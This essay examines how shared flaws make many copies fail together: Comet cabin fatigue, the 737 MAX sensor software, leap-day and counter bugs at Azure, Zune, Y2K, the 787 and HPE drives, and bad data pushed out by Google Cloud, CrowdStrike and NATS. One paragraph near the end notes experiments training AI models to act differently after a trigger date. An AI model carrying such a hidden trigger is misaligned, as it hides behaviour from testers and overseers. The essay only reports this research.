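The second failure came 88 days after the first, but the fleet spent about 71 of those days on the ground, where fatigue cracks don't grow. If G-ALYY had kept flying at its usual rate, it would probably have reached its 900th flight in late January, less than three weeks after Elba. BOAC's decision to stop flying created most of the apparent warning window.

A grounding of this kind delays wear-out failures by about as long as it lasts. It doesn't restore any of the life already used, so it helps only if somebody finds the flaw in the meantime. BOAC quickly noticed the failure and acted, but the response failed because nobody had traced the cause first.

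The second accident made that step much easier. Both aircraft had broken up near the top of the climb, after about the same time in the air, and the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many other explanations. Ten days after Naples, Sir Arnold Hall, the director at Farnborough, decided to test a whole cabin under repeated loading as one of several lines of inquiry. The tests began in early June, and once the cabin split, the investigation focused mainly on fatigue. In August, after a wider search, an Italian fishing boat brought up the piece of cabin roof where the Elba aircraft had first broken apart.

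The tank test started about eight weeks after the Naples accident. If Hall had begun the same work the day after Elba, the test could have been running in early March, about two weeks before passengers flew again. It might not have produced a failure by then, but it would have been a strong reason to wait. Nobody suggested such a test in January because de Havilland already had one that seemed to settle the matter.

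### A reassuring test

The rules required a cabin to show no permanent damage at one and a third times its working pressure. De Havilland tested its cabin to twice the working pressure, and experts believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in normal service.

By mid-1952 engineers were starting to doubt that assumption, and British officials drafted requirements for repeated loading tests. In July 1953, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, de Havilland began repeatedly applying the working pressure to its old test section of the forward cabin. The section cracked at the corner of a window after about 16,000 cycles, on top of some 2,000 from earlier tests. The company expected each Comet to make 10,000 flights in its life. The crack did not seem alarming, because the section had lasted nearly twice that many cycles and more than 20 times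 as many as any Comet had flown.

But the test section no longer matched the cabins in service. Engineers had loaded it about 30 times above its working pressure, including twice to double that pressure. These loads made the metal at the window corners yield and stay slightly stretched, while the surrounding skin sprang back. When the section was next brought to normal pressure, the stretched metal carried less stress than before, which made these weakest points more resistant to fatigue.

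The FAA case study calls this process cold-working and identifies using one specimen for both tests as the significant mistake. No production Comet had been through anything comparable. The highest pressure applied to the tank airframe before its test was one and a third times the working level.

Cohen regarded the overloading as at least a partial explanation. The test section also differed in being only 26 feet long, with a stiff bulkhead closing its open end rather near the windows of interest. It was also a single specimen from a population whose lives might vary ninefold. The draft British rules called for repeated tests at pressures above the normal working level, partly to allow for that variation, but de Havilland applied little more than the working pressure. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, knew that overloading might lengthen the section's life but judged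 that the margin was large enough anyway. Cohen found his judgment reasonable given what was known at the time.

In 1956 the British authorities changed the rules to require that fatigue tests use a complete cabin that had never been strength-tested.

In another test, in November 1953, engineers who had repaired a door on the Elba aircraft pressurised the cabin to 11 pounds per square inch, about a third above its working pressure. The aircraft passed, but broke up two months later. The test showed only that no crack was yet large enough to burst the cabin at that pressure. At the rate it was flying, the aircraft made perhaps 120 more flights after the test, so an occasional test of this kind would have caught the flaw only if it was done in a fairly short period before the breakup.

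### The 737 MAX and its sensors

Flaws in the Boeing 737 MAX's software did not cause simultaneous failures, even though software does not wear out and copies of a program are identical in a way that no two Comets were.

The flaw was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading could make the software push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Every MAX carried the same code from its first day in service, but the code was harmless as long as the aircraft's own sensor worked.

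A faulty reading on one aircraft had no effect on any other. On 29 October 2018, a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing the total to 346 deaths. In the 132 days between the two accidents, the rest of the fleet flew normally with the same flaw.

Unlike a Comet cabin, the software was no closer to failure after 1,000 flights than after one. This is roughly the chance-trigger case, although the sensors may have aged and some crews were better able than others to recover.

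The FAA first responded on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, with an emergency instruction telling pilots how to deal with a false activation. The instruction was meant to make a false activation less likely to end in a crash, but it left both the flaw and its trigger in place.

This depended on pilots recognising the problem in time, which was questionable. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had evidence from one of its own test pilots as early as 2012 that some pilots might not react quickly enough to an unwanted activation. BOAC had grounded its fleet without knowing the cause. In 2018, the FAA had a good idea of the cause within days, but it chose an inadequate remedy and kept the fleet flying.

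### Fifteen more crashes

The FAA also calculated what would happen if nobody fixed the software, using its standard method for aircraft already in service, from its *TARAM Handbook*. FlightGlobal reported that FAA staff completed the MAX analysis on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the first crash.

The FAA estimated that the 737 MAX would have 15.4 further fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. According to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019), the analysts assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a life of about 45 years. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives a life of 30 to 40 years and a predicted death toll of 2,921. The details became public only in December 2019, when the House Transportation Committee released the document. Peter DeFazio, the committee's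 chairman, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft as soon as it had the result, and said that similar analyses for other aircraft had predicted ten fatal accidents or fewer.

The FAA answered that the analysis had supported the agency's instruction to pilots, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). There is some logic to this. Fifteen crashes over 45 years is one every 2.9 years, which makes a weaker case for grounding than the total suggests. If Boeing needed a few months to correct the software, the expected number of crashes in that time was well below one (0.17 for six months). The rate also assumed 4,800 aircraft, only a fraction of which existed in 2018.

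On these figures, the chance of another crash between 3 December and 10 March was at most 9 percent, and it should have been lower for the much smaller fleet actually flying. The estimate was probably too low, although the second crash could have been bad luck.

A cruder calculation would have been more alarming. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and the first crash came about 20 months later. At one crash every 20 months, the chance of another within 132 days is about 20 percent, and the true figure would have been somewhat higher because the fleet was growing. But a single crash is very little evidence. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a rate based on one failure runs from about one-fortieth of the observed rate to about five and a half times it. With a range this wide, whether to keep flying depends mostly on how bad a second crash would be, rather than on the central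 estimate.

Actual experience was much worse than either calculation. A *Wall Street Journal* article, reposted by ProgramBusiness as *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, cites unofficial industry estimates of about two fatal accidents per million MAX flights by the time of the grounding. The previous generation of 737 had about one per ten million flights.

Critics later faulted the FAA's analysis partly for false precision. The Columbian describes an independent report that found the analysis used subjective judgments in place of data. Analysts had only one crash to study, so they had to guess how often sensors would fail and how often crews would cope, and an estimate of 15.4 was more precise than those guesses could support.

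### Three more days

The United States was the last country to ground the MAX after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA did so on 13 March, three days after the accident. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later reviewed the delay. Shepardson (2023) reported in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* that individual FAA engineers had recommended a grounding while the accident was under investigation. According to AVweb's *FAA Brass Overruled Engineers On MAX Grounding*, the engineers had immediately noticed the similarity to the Lion Air crash.

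An early estimate from the engineers put the chance of another accident at 25 percent within 60 days. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* reports that this figure never went through management review because detailed flight data was lacking. The estimate corresponds to about one crash every seven months. That is about five times the rate in the December analysis, a sharp increase that was warranted after two failures.

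FAA officials hesitated to ground the fleet because they wanted evidence that the two crashes shared a cause. AVweb reported that early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that the second crash might not involve MCAS.

Waiting for that evidence was risky, but much less so than the delay before it. Even at the engineers' rate, the chance of another crash in those three days was about 1.4 percent. At the same rate, the chance would have been 47 percent over the previous 132 days, when the FAA and Boeing treated the first crash as a manageable problem.

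Boeing eventually changed MCAS to stop activating repeatedly and to use two sensors, so one broken sensor no longer triggers the failure. If each sensor gave a false reading on one flight in 100,000, and the faults were independent, both would be wrong on one flight in ten billion. The real improvement is smaller because one cause can affect both sensors, such as ice forming on both sides of the aircraft or a technician making the same mistake twice.

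### Radiation and solar storms

Fast particles from space are another chance trigger for failures in aircraft electronics. They produce showers of smaller particles in the atmosphere, one of which can change a stored 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. Data checks in the software usually catch the error, but without the right check the software may act on it. In November 2025, after an incident involving one aircraft, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on its A320 family of airliners.

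Each particle hits one computer, so on an ordinary day this is an individual trigger, like a broken sensor. But a solar storm can raise the number of particles over a large part of the world for several hours, which makes the trigger partly shared, like a heatwave. The storm could affect many aircraft at the same time, particularly those flying high and near the poles, where the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field give less protection.

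How much a storm would bunch the failures together depends on how often they normally occur. Suppose a fleet normally has one failure every five years, and a five-hour storm raises the rate a hundredfold for every aircraft. The chance of at least one failure during the storm is about 1 percent. The storm would have to multiply the rate almost 9,000 times for the expected number of failures in those five hours to reach one. If the fleet normally has ten failures a year instead, the expected number during the hundredfold storm is 0.57, and the chance of two or more is 11 percent.

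If a flaw has caused one known failure in a large fleet, a storm seems unlikely to make dozens of aircraft fail together unless the software's failure rate rises much faster than the radiation level. That could happen if a program can correct one altered bit but not two. Doubling the number of hits would then roughly quadruple the chance that two fall close enough together to defeat the correction, and a hundredfold increase would raise that chance about 10,000 times. The failure rate on quiet days would therefore badly understate the danger of a storm.

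Investigators can't distinguish between these cases from a single incident. They can't even tell whether a storm was involved, since some radiation from outside the solar system is always present. They would learn more from radiation measurements from that time and maintenance records from across the fleet. If a storm had raised the rate for all aircraft, more of them than usual should have logged small, corrected memory errors during the same few hours.

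### Rare faults in large fleets

A shared software flaw causes simultaneous failures only when its trigger reaches the copies at the same time. The software on the 737 MAX would have responded the same way on every aircraft if all the sensors had failed together, but they failed at different times, so the crashes happened at different times.

A trigger can also be very rare for any one copy. If all 4,800 aircraft in the FAA's analysis served for the full 45 years, 15.4 crashes would mean one for every 14,000 years of service. With a more realistic 25 years per aircraft, it would be one in about 7,800. If Boeing had flown ten test aircraft for a year, with ordinary sensors on ordinary routes, the chance of a fatal accident from the flaw would have been only about 0.1 percent. Engineers could have found the flaw by deliberately feeding the software a false reading, but ordinary use would almost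 certainly not have revealed it before the aircraft went on sale.

Commercial software seems to have many faults like this. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of failures in the company's large programs. Most of the faults customers had run into were triggered so rarely that any one customer was unlikely ever to encounter them, and a small minority of faults caused a large share of the failures.

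In a program with a million installations, a fault that each copy meets once in 10,000 years would appear about twice a week. But the manufacturer might not recognise it, because two complaints a week about a crash that nobody can reproduce look much like the usual complaints caused by user error and failing hardware.

If the failures are minor, the owners may reasonably leave such a fault alone, since any repair could introduce another. But a low failure rate in ordinary use is reassuring only about the triggers that occur in ordinary use. A program can run on a million computers for years before a particular date triggers a fault on all of them at once.

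## Dates, clocks and running-time counters

A clock can trigger a shared flaw in two ways. A calendar trigger affects every copy whose clock shows a particular date. A running-time counter measures how long a copy has been switched on and triggers the failure after a fixed time, so copies started together fail together and one started a month later fails a month later.

A counter that begins at the same moment in every copy acts as a calendar trigger. Many Unix systems, for example, count the seconds since the start of 1970, regardless of when each computer started. Those that store the count as a signed 32-bit number will all overflow in the same second in January 2038.

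### Leap day at Microsoft

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, runs customers' programs on virtual machines hosted on physical servers. When a virtual machine starts, a program inside it called the guest agent creates a certificate that lets the server send it encrypted passwords and keys. The certificate is valid for a year, and Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) explains that the agent worked out the expiry date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which doesn't exist, so the agent failed to create the certificate and shut down.

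The agent didn't report an error, so the server waited 25 minutes for it and then restarted the virtual machine, which failed again. After three attempts, or 75 minutes, the server's software treated this as a hardware fault and reported the whole server as faulty. The system that managed each cluster of about 1,000 servers then took that server out of use and recreated its virtual machines on healthy ones. Each recreated machine needed a new certificate and failed in the same way, so the healthy servers soon looked faulty too.

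This procedure works well for a broken server, because the next server is probably fine. But because the flaw was shared, the procedure let a fault in new virtual machines threaten ones that had been running normally. Microsoft had also limited how many servers in a cluster could be marked faulty. Once a cluster reached the limit, automatic repairs and software updates stopped and staff received an alarm. The limit worked as a partial grounding that didn't require anyone to understand the fault.

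| Universal time | Time since trigger | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February, 00:00 | 0 | New virtual machines start to fail |
| 01:15 | 1 h 15 min | The first clusters reach the limit and alert staff |
| 02:38 | 2 h 38 min | Developers identify the flaw |
| 02:55 | 2 h 55 min | Microsoft stops customers worldwide from creating or changing deployments |
| 10:11 | 10 h 11 min | Microsoft starts sending the repair to all clusters |
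| 10:47 | 10 h 47 min | A faulty repair cuts off every virtual machine in seven clusters |
| 13:23 | 13 h 23 min | Customers can manage their programs again in most clusters |
| 1 March, 10:15 | 34 h 15 min | Microsoft reports all services healthy |

The date reached every cluster at the same moment, but only virtual machines created on that day could fail. The clusters that hit the limit after exactly 75 minutes were in the middle of a software update, which exposed them to the flaw immediately. Failures spread more slowly through the other clusters, and most customers with several virtual machines kept at least some of them. The trigger therefore acted over the whole day rather than all at once, so a quick response could still save many copies.

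Microsoft took just under three hours to protect the rest by switching off customers' ability to create new virtual machines, which it had never done before. The three 25-minute waits took up nearly half of that time, and the company later promised to make such errors visible sooner.

The repair caused the second outage. Seven clusters had only just begun the update, so engineers prepared a different package for them and sent it to all their servers at once instead of in the usual stages. They had tested the package on one server but had not checked whether the virtual machines could reach the network. It disconnected virtual machines that the leap-day failure had not affected.

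With hindsight, waiting would have been better for those seven clusters. A certificate created on 1 March would have had a valid expiry date, so the flaw would have stopped causing failures at midnight, 21 hours after Microsoft switched off the affected function. In the other clusters, the repair gave customers back control about ten and a half hours before midnight. In the seven, engineers were still restoring damaged servers by hand well after midnight. But some servers would have needed attention anyway, and few companies would be comfortable telling customers to wait until the next day.

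### A million frozen music players

On 31 December 2008, the 30-gigabyte model of Microsoft's Zune music player froze, and owners had to wait until the next day to use it. The Los Angeles Times' *Surviving Z2K* (2009) puts the number of affected players at about one million. Microsoft's *Advisory* (2008) traced the problem to the way the clock software handled the last day of a leap year. Other Zune models worked normally.

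The Zune's clock stored the date as the number of days since 1 January 1980, according to ITPro Today's *Problem with Zune was Toshiba’s fault, not Microsoft’s*. To convert this into a year, month and day, the software used a loop that subtracted one year's worth of days at a time until less than a year was left. On the 366th day of a leap year, the remaining number was too large for the loop to end but too small for it to subtract another year, so the loop ran forever.

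The model dated from 2006, so no player had been through a leap year before. Microsoft isolated the fault within the day, but this did little to help players that had already frozen. The company told owners to let the battery run down and restart the player after noon Greenwich time on 1 January.

### The year 2000

The year-2000 problem also had a calendar trigger, but people knew the date long in advance. Wikipedia's *Year 2000 problem* lists a 1984 book on the subject. Programmers had started storing years as two digits in the 1950s and 1960s because computer memory was expensive. They expected companies to replace the programs in time, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many companies didn't, and a program that read "00" as 1900 could miscalculate or stop.

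When the trigger date is known, engineers can also test for the failure in advance. EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"* describes a 1990s experiment in which a US missile warning system malfunctioned after its clocks were turned forward to 1 January 2000. The experiment triggered the actual flaw years early and did no harm.

Some ordinary programs failed early because they handled future dates, and these failures served as warnings. In the late 1990s, some shops' payment terminals rejected credit cards that expired in 2000. Barton (1999), in *Y2K*, expected trouble in accounting systems on 31 March 1999, when many businesses would start a financial year that ended in 2000. The same flaw and the same date could therefore cause failures years apart, depending on how far ahead each program handled dates.

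The consultancy Gartner Group projected Y2K failures from before 1998 until 2003, with only a portion of them at the turn of the year 2000. For equipment with built-in chips, however, it expected a spike at midnight. The Senate committee reproduced this forecast in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Gartner also thought the problems would peak in mid-2000, but the committee expected only minor nuisances by then.

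### Eighteen hours' notice from New Zealand

Programs that depended on local time reached midnight at staggered times across time zones. New Zealand reached midnight at 6 a.m. on 31 December Washington time, 18 hours before Washington did. Eastern Australia followed two hours later and Japan two hours after that.

In 1996, computers at the Comalco aluminium smelter in New Zealand shut down because they had not allowed for the leap year, and an identical plant in Tasmania failed in the same way two hours later. *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000* (Wolf, 1999) attributes this account to Clare Pinder, the director of New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission. In principle, the Tasmanian plant had two hours of warning, but a warning helps only if someone passes it on, and two hours is very little time to find a fault in a control system.

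Governments arranged the reporting of Y2K problems before the date change. The United States set up a $50 million information center to receive reports from more than 100 countries, according to ATM Marketplace's *Info center on alert for Y2K glitches* (1999). In ADST's *Ringing in Y2K on Fiji* (2013), a diplomat recalls that the American embassy there had a long list of things to check and that Washington wanted an answer by 00:15. The World Bank-funded International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) collected reports from 159 countries before and after the change.

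Nuclear regulators had a separate network, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1999) had tested in October. By late December, 33 of the 34 countries with nuclear power had joined, Scoop reported. The network also carried reports that nothing had happened, which was sensible because silence from New Zealand could have meant either that everything was working or that the telephones had failed.

At 2 a.m. in New Zealand, 16 hours before midnight in Washington, officials reported no interruptions in any of the 12 sectors they were monitoring, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *All well says Y2K commission*. American regulators then cleared nuclear plants one time zone at a time. At 1:30 a.m. on 1 January, 95 of the 103 operating reactors had made the change safely and eight in the western states had yet to do so, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *All Nuclear Facilities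 in the Midwest Transition Safely Through the Y2K Rollover* (2000).

The early reports were incomplete, though. The Senate committee later listed several faults in New Zealand, including failed computers in ambulances, a police computer outage and ticket machines that rejected bus passes. Some of these may have appeared after 2 a.m. or seemed too small to report. The committee compiled its list partly from news reports and could not verify each case. However, it found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described many. Such reports could probably have ruled out a national blackout, but not a fault in one type of hospital equipment.

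Eighteen hours would probably also have been too short to trace and repair an unfamiliar fault. Even after they had identified the flaw, Azure's developers took about seven and a half hours to write, test and start distributing a very simple correction to their own program. A closer comparison is Japan's Onagawa nuclear plant, where an alarm sounded two minutes after midnight, when midnight in Washington was still almost 14 hours away. Investigators still did not know whether the date was responsible when Computerworld New Zealand's *Computer problems hit three Japan nuclear plants* (2000) appeared the following day. An early failure would have been more useful as a signal to call in staff, switch to manual operation or turn back the clocks, none of which requires a diagnosis.

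Systems that ran on Greenwich time all reached midnight at once, so time zones gave no warning of their failures. An American military satellite system lost its ground station shortly after midnight Greenwich time, early evening in Washington. The most serious of the Japanese faults may have been another example. A display of control-rod positions at a Fukushima plant failed at 8:58 a.m., two minutes before midnight in Greenwich, and engineers found its clock set to 2036. The plant's owner had not established the cause. Azure also used universal time. If its clusters had followed local time, those in Asia would have reached the leap day many hours before those in California.

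Overall, very little went wrong. NS Energy counts 16 computer glitches at nuclear plants worldwide, mostly in monitoring and data transfer. It is less clear how much of this was due to preparation. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion, and critics pointed out that countries that had spent much less did about as well. The International Y2K Cooperation Center answered that those countries depended less on computers and had often started later, when repairs were far cheaper. In 1996 a repair cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and automated tools eventually cut this to a few cents. The center's explanation is plausible, though it had an obvious interest in defending the effort.

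The Y2K Readiness Commission's *Release Y2K Commission* reports a New Zealand survey in which more than a quarter of businesses found potential problems before 1 January 2000 and only 5 percent had any afterwards. This suggests that most of the affected businesses repaired what they found, although some of the potential problems might never have caused a failure.

### The Boeing 787's generators

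Each of the four engine-mounted generators on a Boeing 787 has its own control unit, and all four units run the same software. In 2015 Boeing discovered in a laboratory test that a counter in that software overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units were powered up at the same time, they would enter that mode together and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight. An FAA directive in the Federal Register (2015) warned that this could lead to loss of control.

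The directive doesn't give the counter's unit of time, but hundredths of a second fit almost exactly. A signed 32-bit integer, a common way of storing whole numbers, overflows when it reaches $2^{31}$, and

$$\frac{2^{31}}{100 \times 86{,}400} = 248.55\ \text{days},$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

If control unit $i$ starts at time $s_i$ and overflows after a running time $T$, it fails at $t_i = s_i + T$. The gap between two failures is then

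$$t_i - t_j = s_i - s_j.$$

Each unit fails 248 days after it starts, so the failures are as far apart as the starts were. Suppose mechanics restart one control unit a day for four days. About eight months later, the units would start to fail one a day. After the first failure, the crew would lose one generator and could land with the other three working, and mechanics could then restart the remaining units before they failed. Each unit still has the flaw and will still fail after 248 days without a restart, but the four units will no longer fail together.

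Staggered counters stay staggered only until somebody turns off the whole aircraft, which resets all four to zero together. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to do this at least every 120 days. The counters stayed synchronised but never came near their 248-day limit. Two intervals add up to 240 days, so an airline could miss one power-off and still have eight days to spare. Each power-off took about an hour's work and cost $85. Regular power-offs were a better remedy than staggering because no unit had to fail, but they depended on people remembering to do them. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the routine with corrected software.

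Failures from the same flaw could look simultaneous or staggered, depending on whether the copies being compared are control units or whole aircraft. The four control units in one 787 would have failed at the same instant. Different 787s had started at different times, so a failure in one could have warned the owners of the others.

### Drives that failed by the hour

In November 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) told customers that certain solid-state drives would fail permanently after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. A signed 16-bit integer overflows at 32,768 ($2^{15}$), so the cause was probably an hour counter. HPE (2019) warned that the data would be unrecoverable and that drives put into service together would "likely fail nearly simultaneously".

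This is particularly bad for storage systems, which often spread data over several drives so that they can survive the loss of one or two. Technicians usually install the whole set on the same afternoon. Drives that fail from ordinary wear do so at different times, so a technician can replace each one before the next fails. But a flaw triggered by an hour counter may disable the whole set within an afternoon, in which case the redundancy gives very little protection.

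Failures triggered by an hour counter are unusually predictable. When HPE warned that some of its drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, corrected software was ready for only eight of the 20 models it listed. HPE could tell owners of the other 12 that their drives were safe until the correction arrived in December, because none could reach 32,768 hours before then. In February 2020, a supplier reported a separate flaw that destroyed some other drives after 40,000 hours. HPE calculated that, with one exception, none of its affected products could fail before October, which gave customers about eight months.

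Some owners evidently missed the warning. In July 2022, the discussion site Hacker News went down after its main server and then its backup failed. The Stack reported that users suspected the 40,000-hour flaw. A moderator who posts as dang found this convincing because the main server had written far more data than the backup, so wear should not have destroyed both within hours of each other. But the two servers had been set up at the same time.

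According to a Hacker News thread, the hosting company then put the drives' running time at between 39,984 and 40,032 hours. Both figures are whole numbers of days, so they may be estimates from the installation date rather than readings from the drives. They support the diagnosis without proving it, since another cause would be unlikely to destroy both servers' drives at that age.

This case also shows that after one counter failure, anybody who checks the running time can calculate when every other copy will fail. The warning window then depends on the spread of start times, and the owners can work out its length to the hour. With fatigue, engineers who have seen one failure still have to guess how widely the other lifetimes vary.

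### Known and unknown dates

When people know which date will trigger a flaw, they have warning before anything fails, sometimes years of it. Otherwise, all the affected devices may fail at once, as the Zunes did. Even a well-known date can go unrecognized as a trigger. Everyone at Microsoft knew that 2008 and 2012 were leap years, but nobody had connected this to a particular line of code.

A month-long test will never bring a running-time counter to 248 days, however many control units the engineers run in parallel. They can get around this by starting the counter close to its limit, just as they can set a calendar clock forward, but only if somebody thinks of doing so.

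Repairs can also replace a known failure date with one that people forget. Many programmers dealt with the year 2000 by keeping two-digit years and choosing a "pivot" year. The program would read years below the pivot as 20-something and the rest as 19-something. Those programs may fail when the pivot year approaches, as the Senate committee pointed out, and the people who chose it will probably have moved on by then.

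An unexpected date can trigger a failure even during a careful search for date faults. At midnight on 28 February 1999, all the editorial computers at the *New Zealand Herald* locked up, displaying the date as 29 February 1999. Barton reported that the software had just had an extensive year-2000 upgrade and that nobody could explain the fault. Other New Zealand sites with the same operating system had no trouble, so checking them the day before would not have revealed the fault.

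In experiments, researchers have also trained AI models to behave differently depending on the apparent date. If every running instance of such a model received the current date with its instructions, the trigger would reach all of them on the same day. Testers who didn't know which date to try could easily miss it.

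## One bad input sent to every copy

A date reaches every copy without anybody sending it. Companies also deliberately send inputs to every copy, usually settings, rules or lists that control what the program does. They can choose how quickly to send these, and several companies that released new code slowly and carefully have sent new data everywhere within seconds.

### Blank fields at Google Cloud

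When a customer's program asks Google Cloud to do something, a Google program called Service Control first checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded a usage limit. Each region of the world has its own installation of Service Control and its own copy of the rules for these checks, which are called policies.

According to Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added new usage checks on 29 May 2025. The code could not handle a policy with blank fields. Google installed it region by region, so that any fault would appear in one region before it reached the next. But the flawed code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the flaw reached every region without causing a failure.

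At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the policy, tried to use a missing value and crashed. It then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

| Time since the failure began | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are working on the problem |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause and are preparing to bypass the new checks |
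| 25 minutes | The bypass is ready |
| 40 minutes | The bypass is in place, and the smaller regions start to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google publishes its first notice to customers |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovers in us-central1, one of the largest regions |

Google responded very quickly. Microsoft's engineers, by comparison, took almost three hours to switch off the affected function on leap day in 2012. Google's developers had built an off switch for the new checks in advance, called a "red button". But every region crashed before anybody could press it, so the quick response saved no copies, as expected from the calculation for a shared trigger. Unlike a crashed aircraft, a crashed program can run again, so the response did shorten the outage.

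Google's first public notice took an hour because the outage had also disabled the site that publishes such notices. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

To outsiders, the failure looked more gradual than it was. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the monitoring company's own measurements, compares it to lights dimming rather than going out. Identical requests to Fitbit failed from some parts of the world and succeeded from others. ThousandEyes partly attributes this to the bad data spreading unevenly, but that is hard to reconcile with Google's account that the data was copied within seconds. Its other explanation seems better: services check permissions at different times, and each can keep working until its next check. GitLab's first problems began about five minutes after the policy change, according to its *Incident Review*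 (2025). A customer who saw one service fail and then another might have thought there was still time to protect the rest, but the copies of Service Control that those services relied on had already failed.

### Restarting every copy together

Google's bypass removed the cause of the crashes within 40 minutes, but us-central1 took up to two hours longer to recover. Service Control runs there as many separate tasks, and each one reads from the region's policy database when it starts. Once the bypass was in place, the tasks all started at about the same time and overloaded the database.

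Suppose 10,000 tasks start in the same second and each sends one request to a database that can answer 500 requests a second. At that rate, the database would clear the queue in 20 seconds. But an overloaded database may complete very few requests, because it wastes capacity on requests that time out before it finishes them. If each unsuccessful task retries exactly one second later, the database receives almost the same load every second.

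The usual remedy is *randomized exponential backoff*. After a failed attempt, each task waits for a random time before trying again, and the maximum wait doubles with each further failure. When the maximum reaches 32 seconds, even 10,000 tasks together make only about 310 requests a second, which the database can handle. Service Control did not do this, so engineers had to limit restarts themselves and send some of the load to other databases.

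The restart was in effect another shared trigger, this time created by the repair. Backoff gives each copy its own random delay, so that their demands are staggered instead of simultaneous. Some Google products that depended on Service Control took even longer to recover. Converlens (2025) puts the end of the whole disruption at 6:18 p.m. Pacific time, about seven and a half hours after it began.

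### CrowdStrike's missing value

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike sends Falcon new detection rules much more often than it updates the program's code.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon that could examine how programs on a Windows computer communicate with each other. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of the new rules listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to read the missing value.

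On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a data file with a rule that required a specific value in the 21st item of a list. The list had only 20 items, so Falcon tried to read memory beyond its end. In an ordinary program, this error would probably have closed only that program. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had several checks that should have caught the mismatch. Its automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st position. A separate program inspected each new data file before release, but it compared the file with the definition, which also specified 21 values, instead of with the code. Four earlier sets of rules had worked on customers' machines. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists that record among the reasons for releasing the July file,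 although none of the earlier rules had used the 21st value.

The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 universal time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Machines already online probably received the file early, in which case withdrawing it in half the time would have saved far fewer than half of the affected devices. A computer that was off or disconnected throughout the 78 minutes was safe. The file was gone by 6:27 a.m. in London, which must have spared many office computers in Britain. In Sydney, it arrived just after 2 p.m. on a working day.

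Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed. Falcon stores its data files on the computer's disk, and its kernel component loads early in startup to catch attacks that begin before other programs are running. A crashed machine would therefore restart, read the bad file and crash again, usually before it could download the corrected version. GeekWire reported that the solution was to start the machine in safe mode, which leaves out most additional software, and delete the file.

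People often had to do this by hand. At ten minutes for each of the 8.5 million machines, the work would take about 700 working years, although companies automated some of it. By 29 July, ten days after the failure, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online.

### A backup with the same software

NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the United Kingdom, had a backup for its flight-plan processing system. The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software. On 28 August 2023, one flight plan caused both systems to fail in less than 20 seconds.

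The plan was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It was valid, but it passed two waypoints with the code DVL. One was Devil's Lake in North Dakota and the other was Deauville in France, about 4,000 nautical miles away. NATS received the airline's original plan together with a more detailed list of waypoints in Europe, and its software had to extract the part of the route over the UK. In its final report, NATS describes what happened:

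1. The software used the detailed list to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace.
2. It found the entry point in the original plan, but the exit point wasn't there. This is allowed, so the software looked for the next waypoint after the exit, which was also missing.
3. The waypoint after that was DVL, meaning Deauville. The software searched the original plan for DVL and found Devil's Lake.
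4. The flight now seemed to leave the UK before entering it. The software could not extract a sensible route, so it shut itself down to avoid giving controllers false information.

The backup then took over, received the same plan and shut down for the same reason.

Separate hardware protects against faults that strike one machine at a time, but adding machines that run the same software doesn't protect against a flight plan that makes that software shut down every time.

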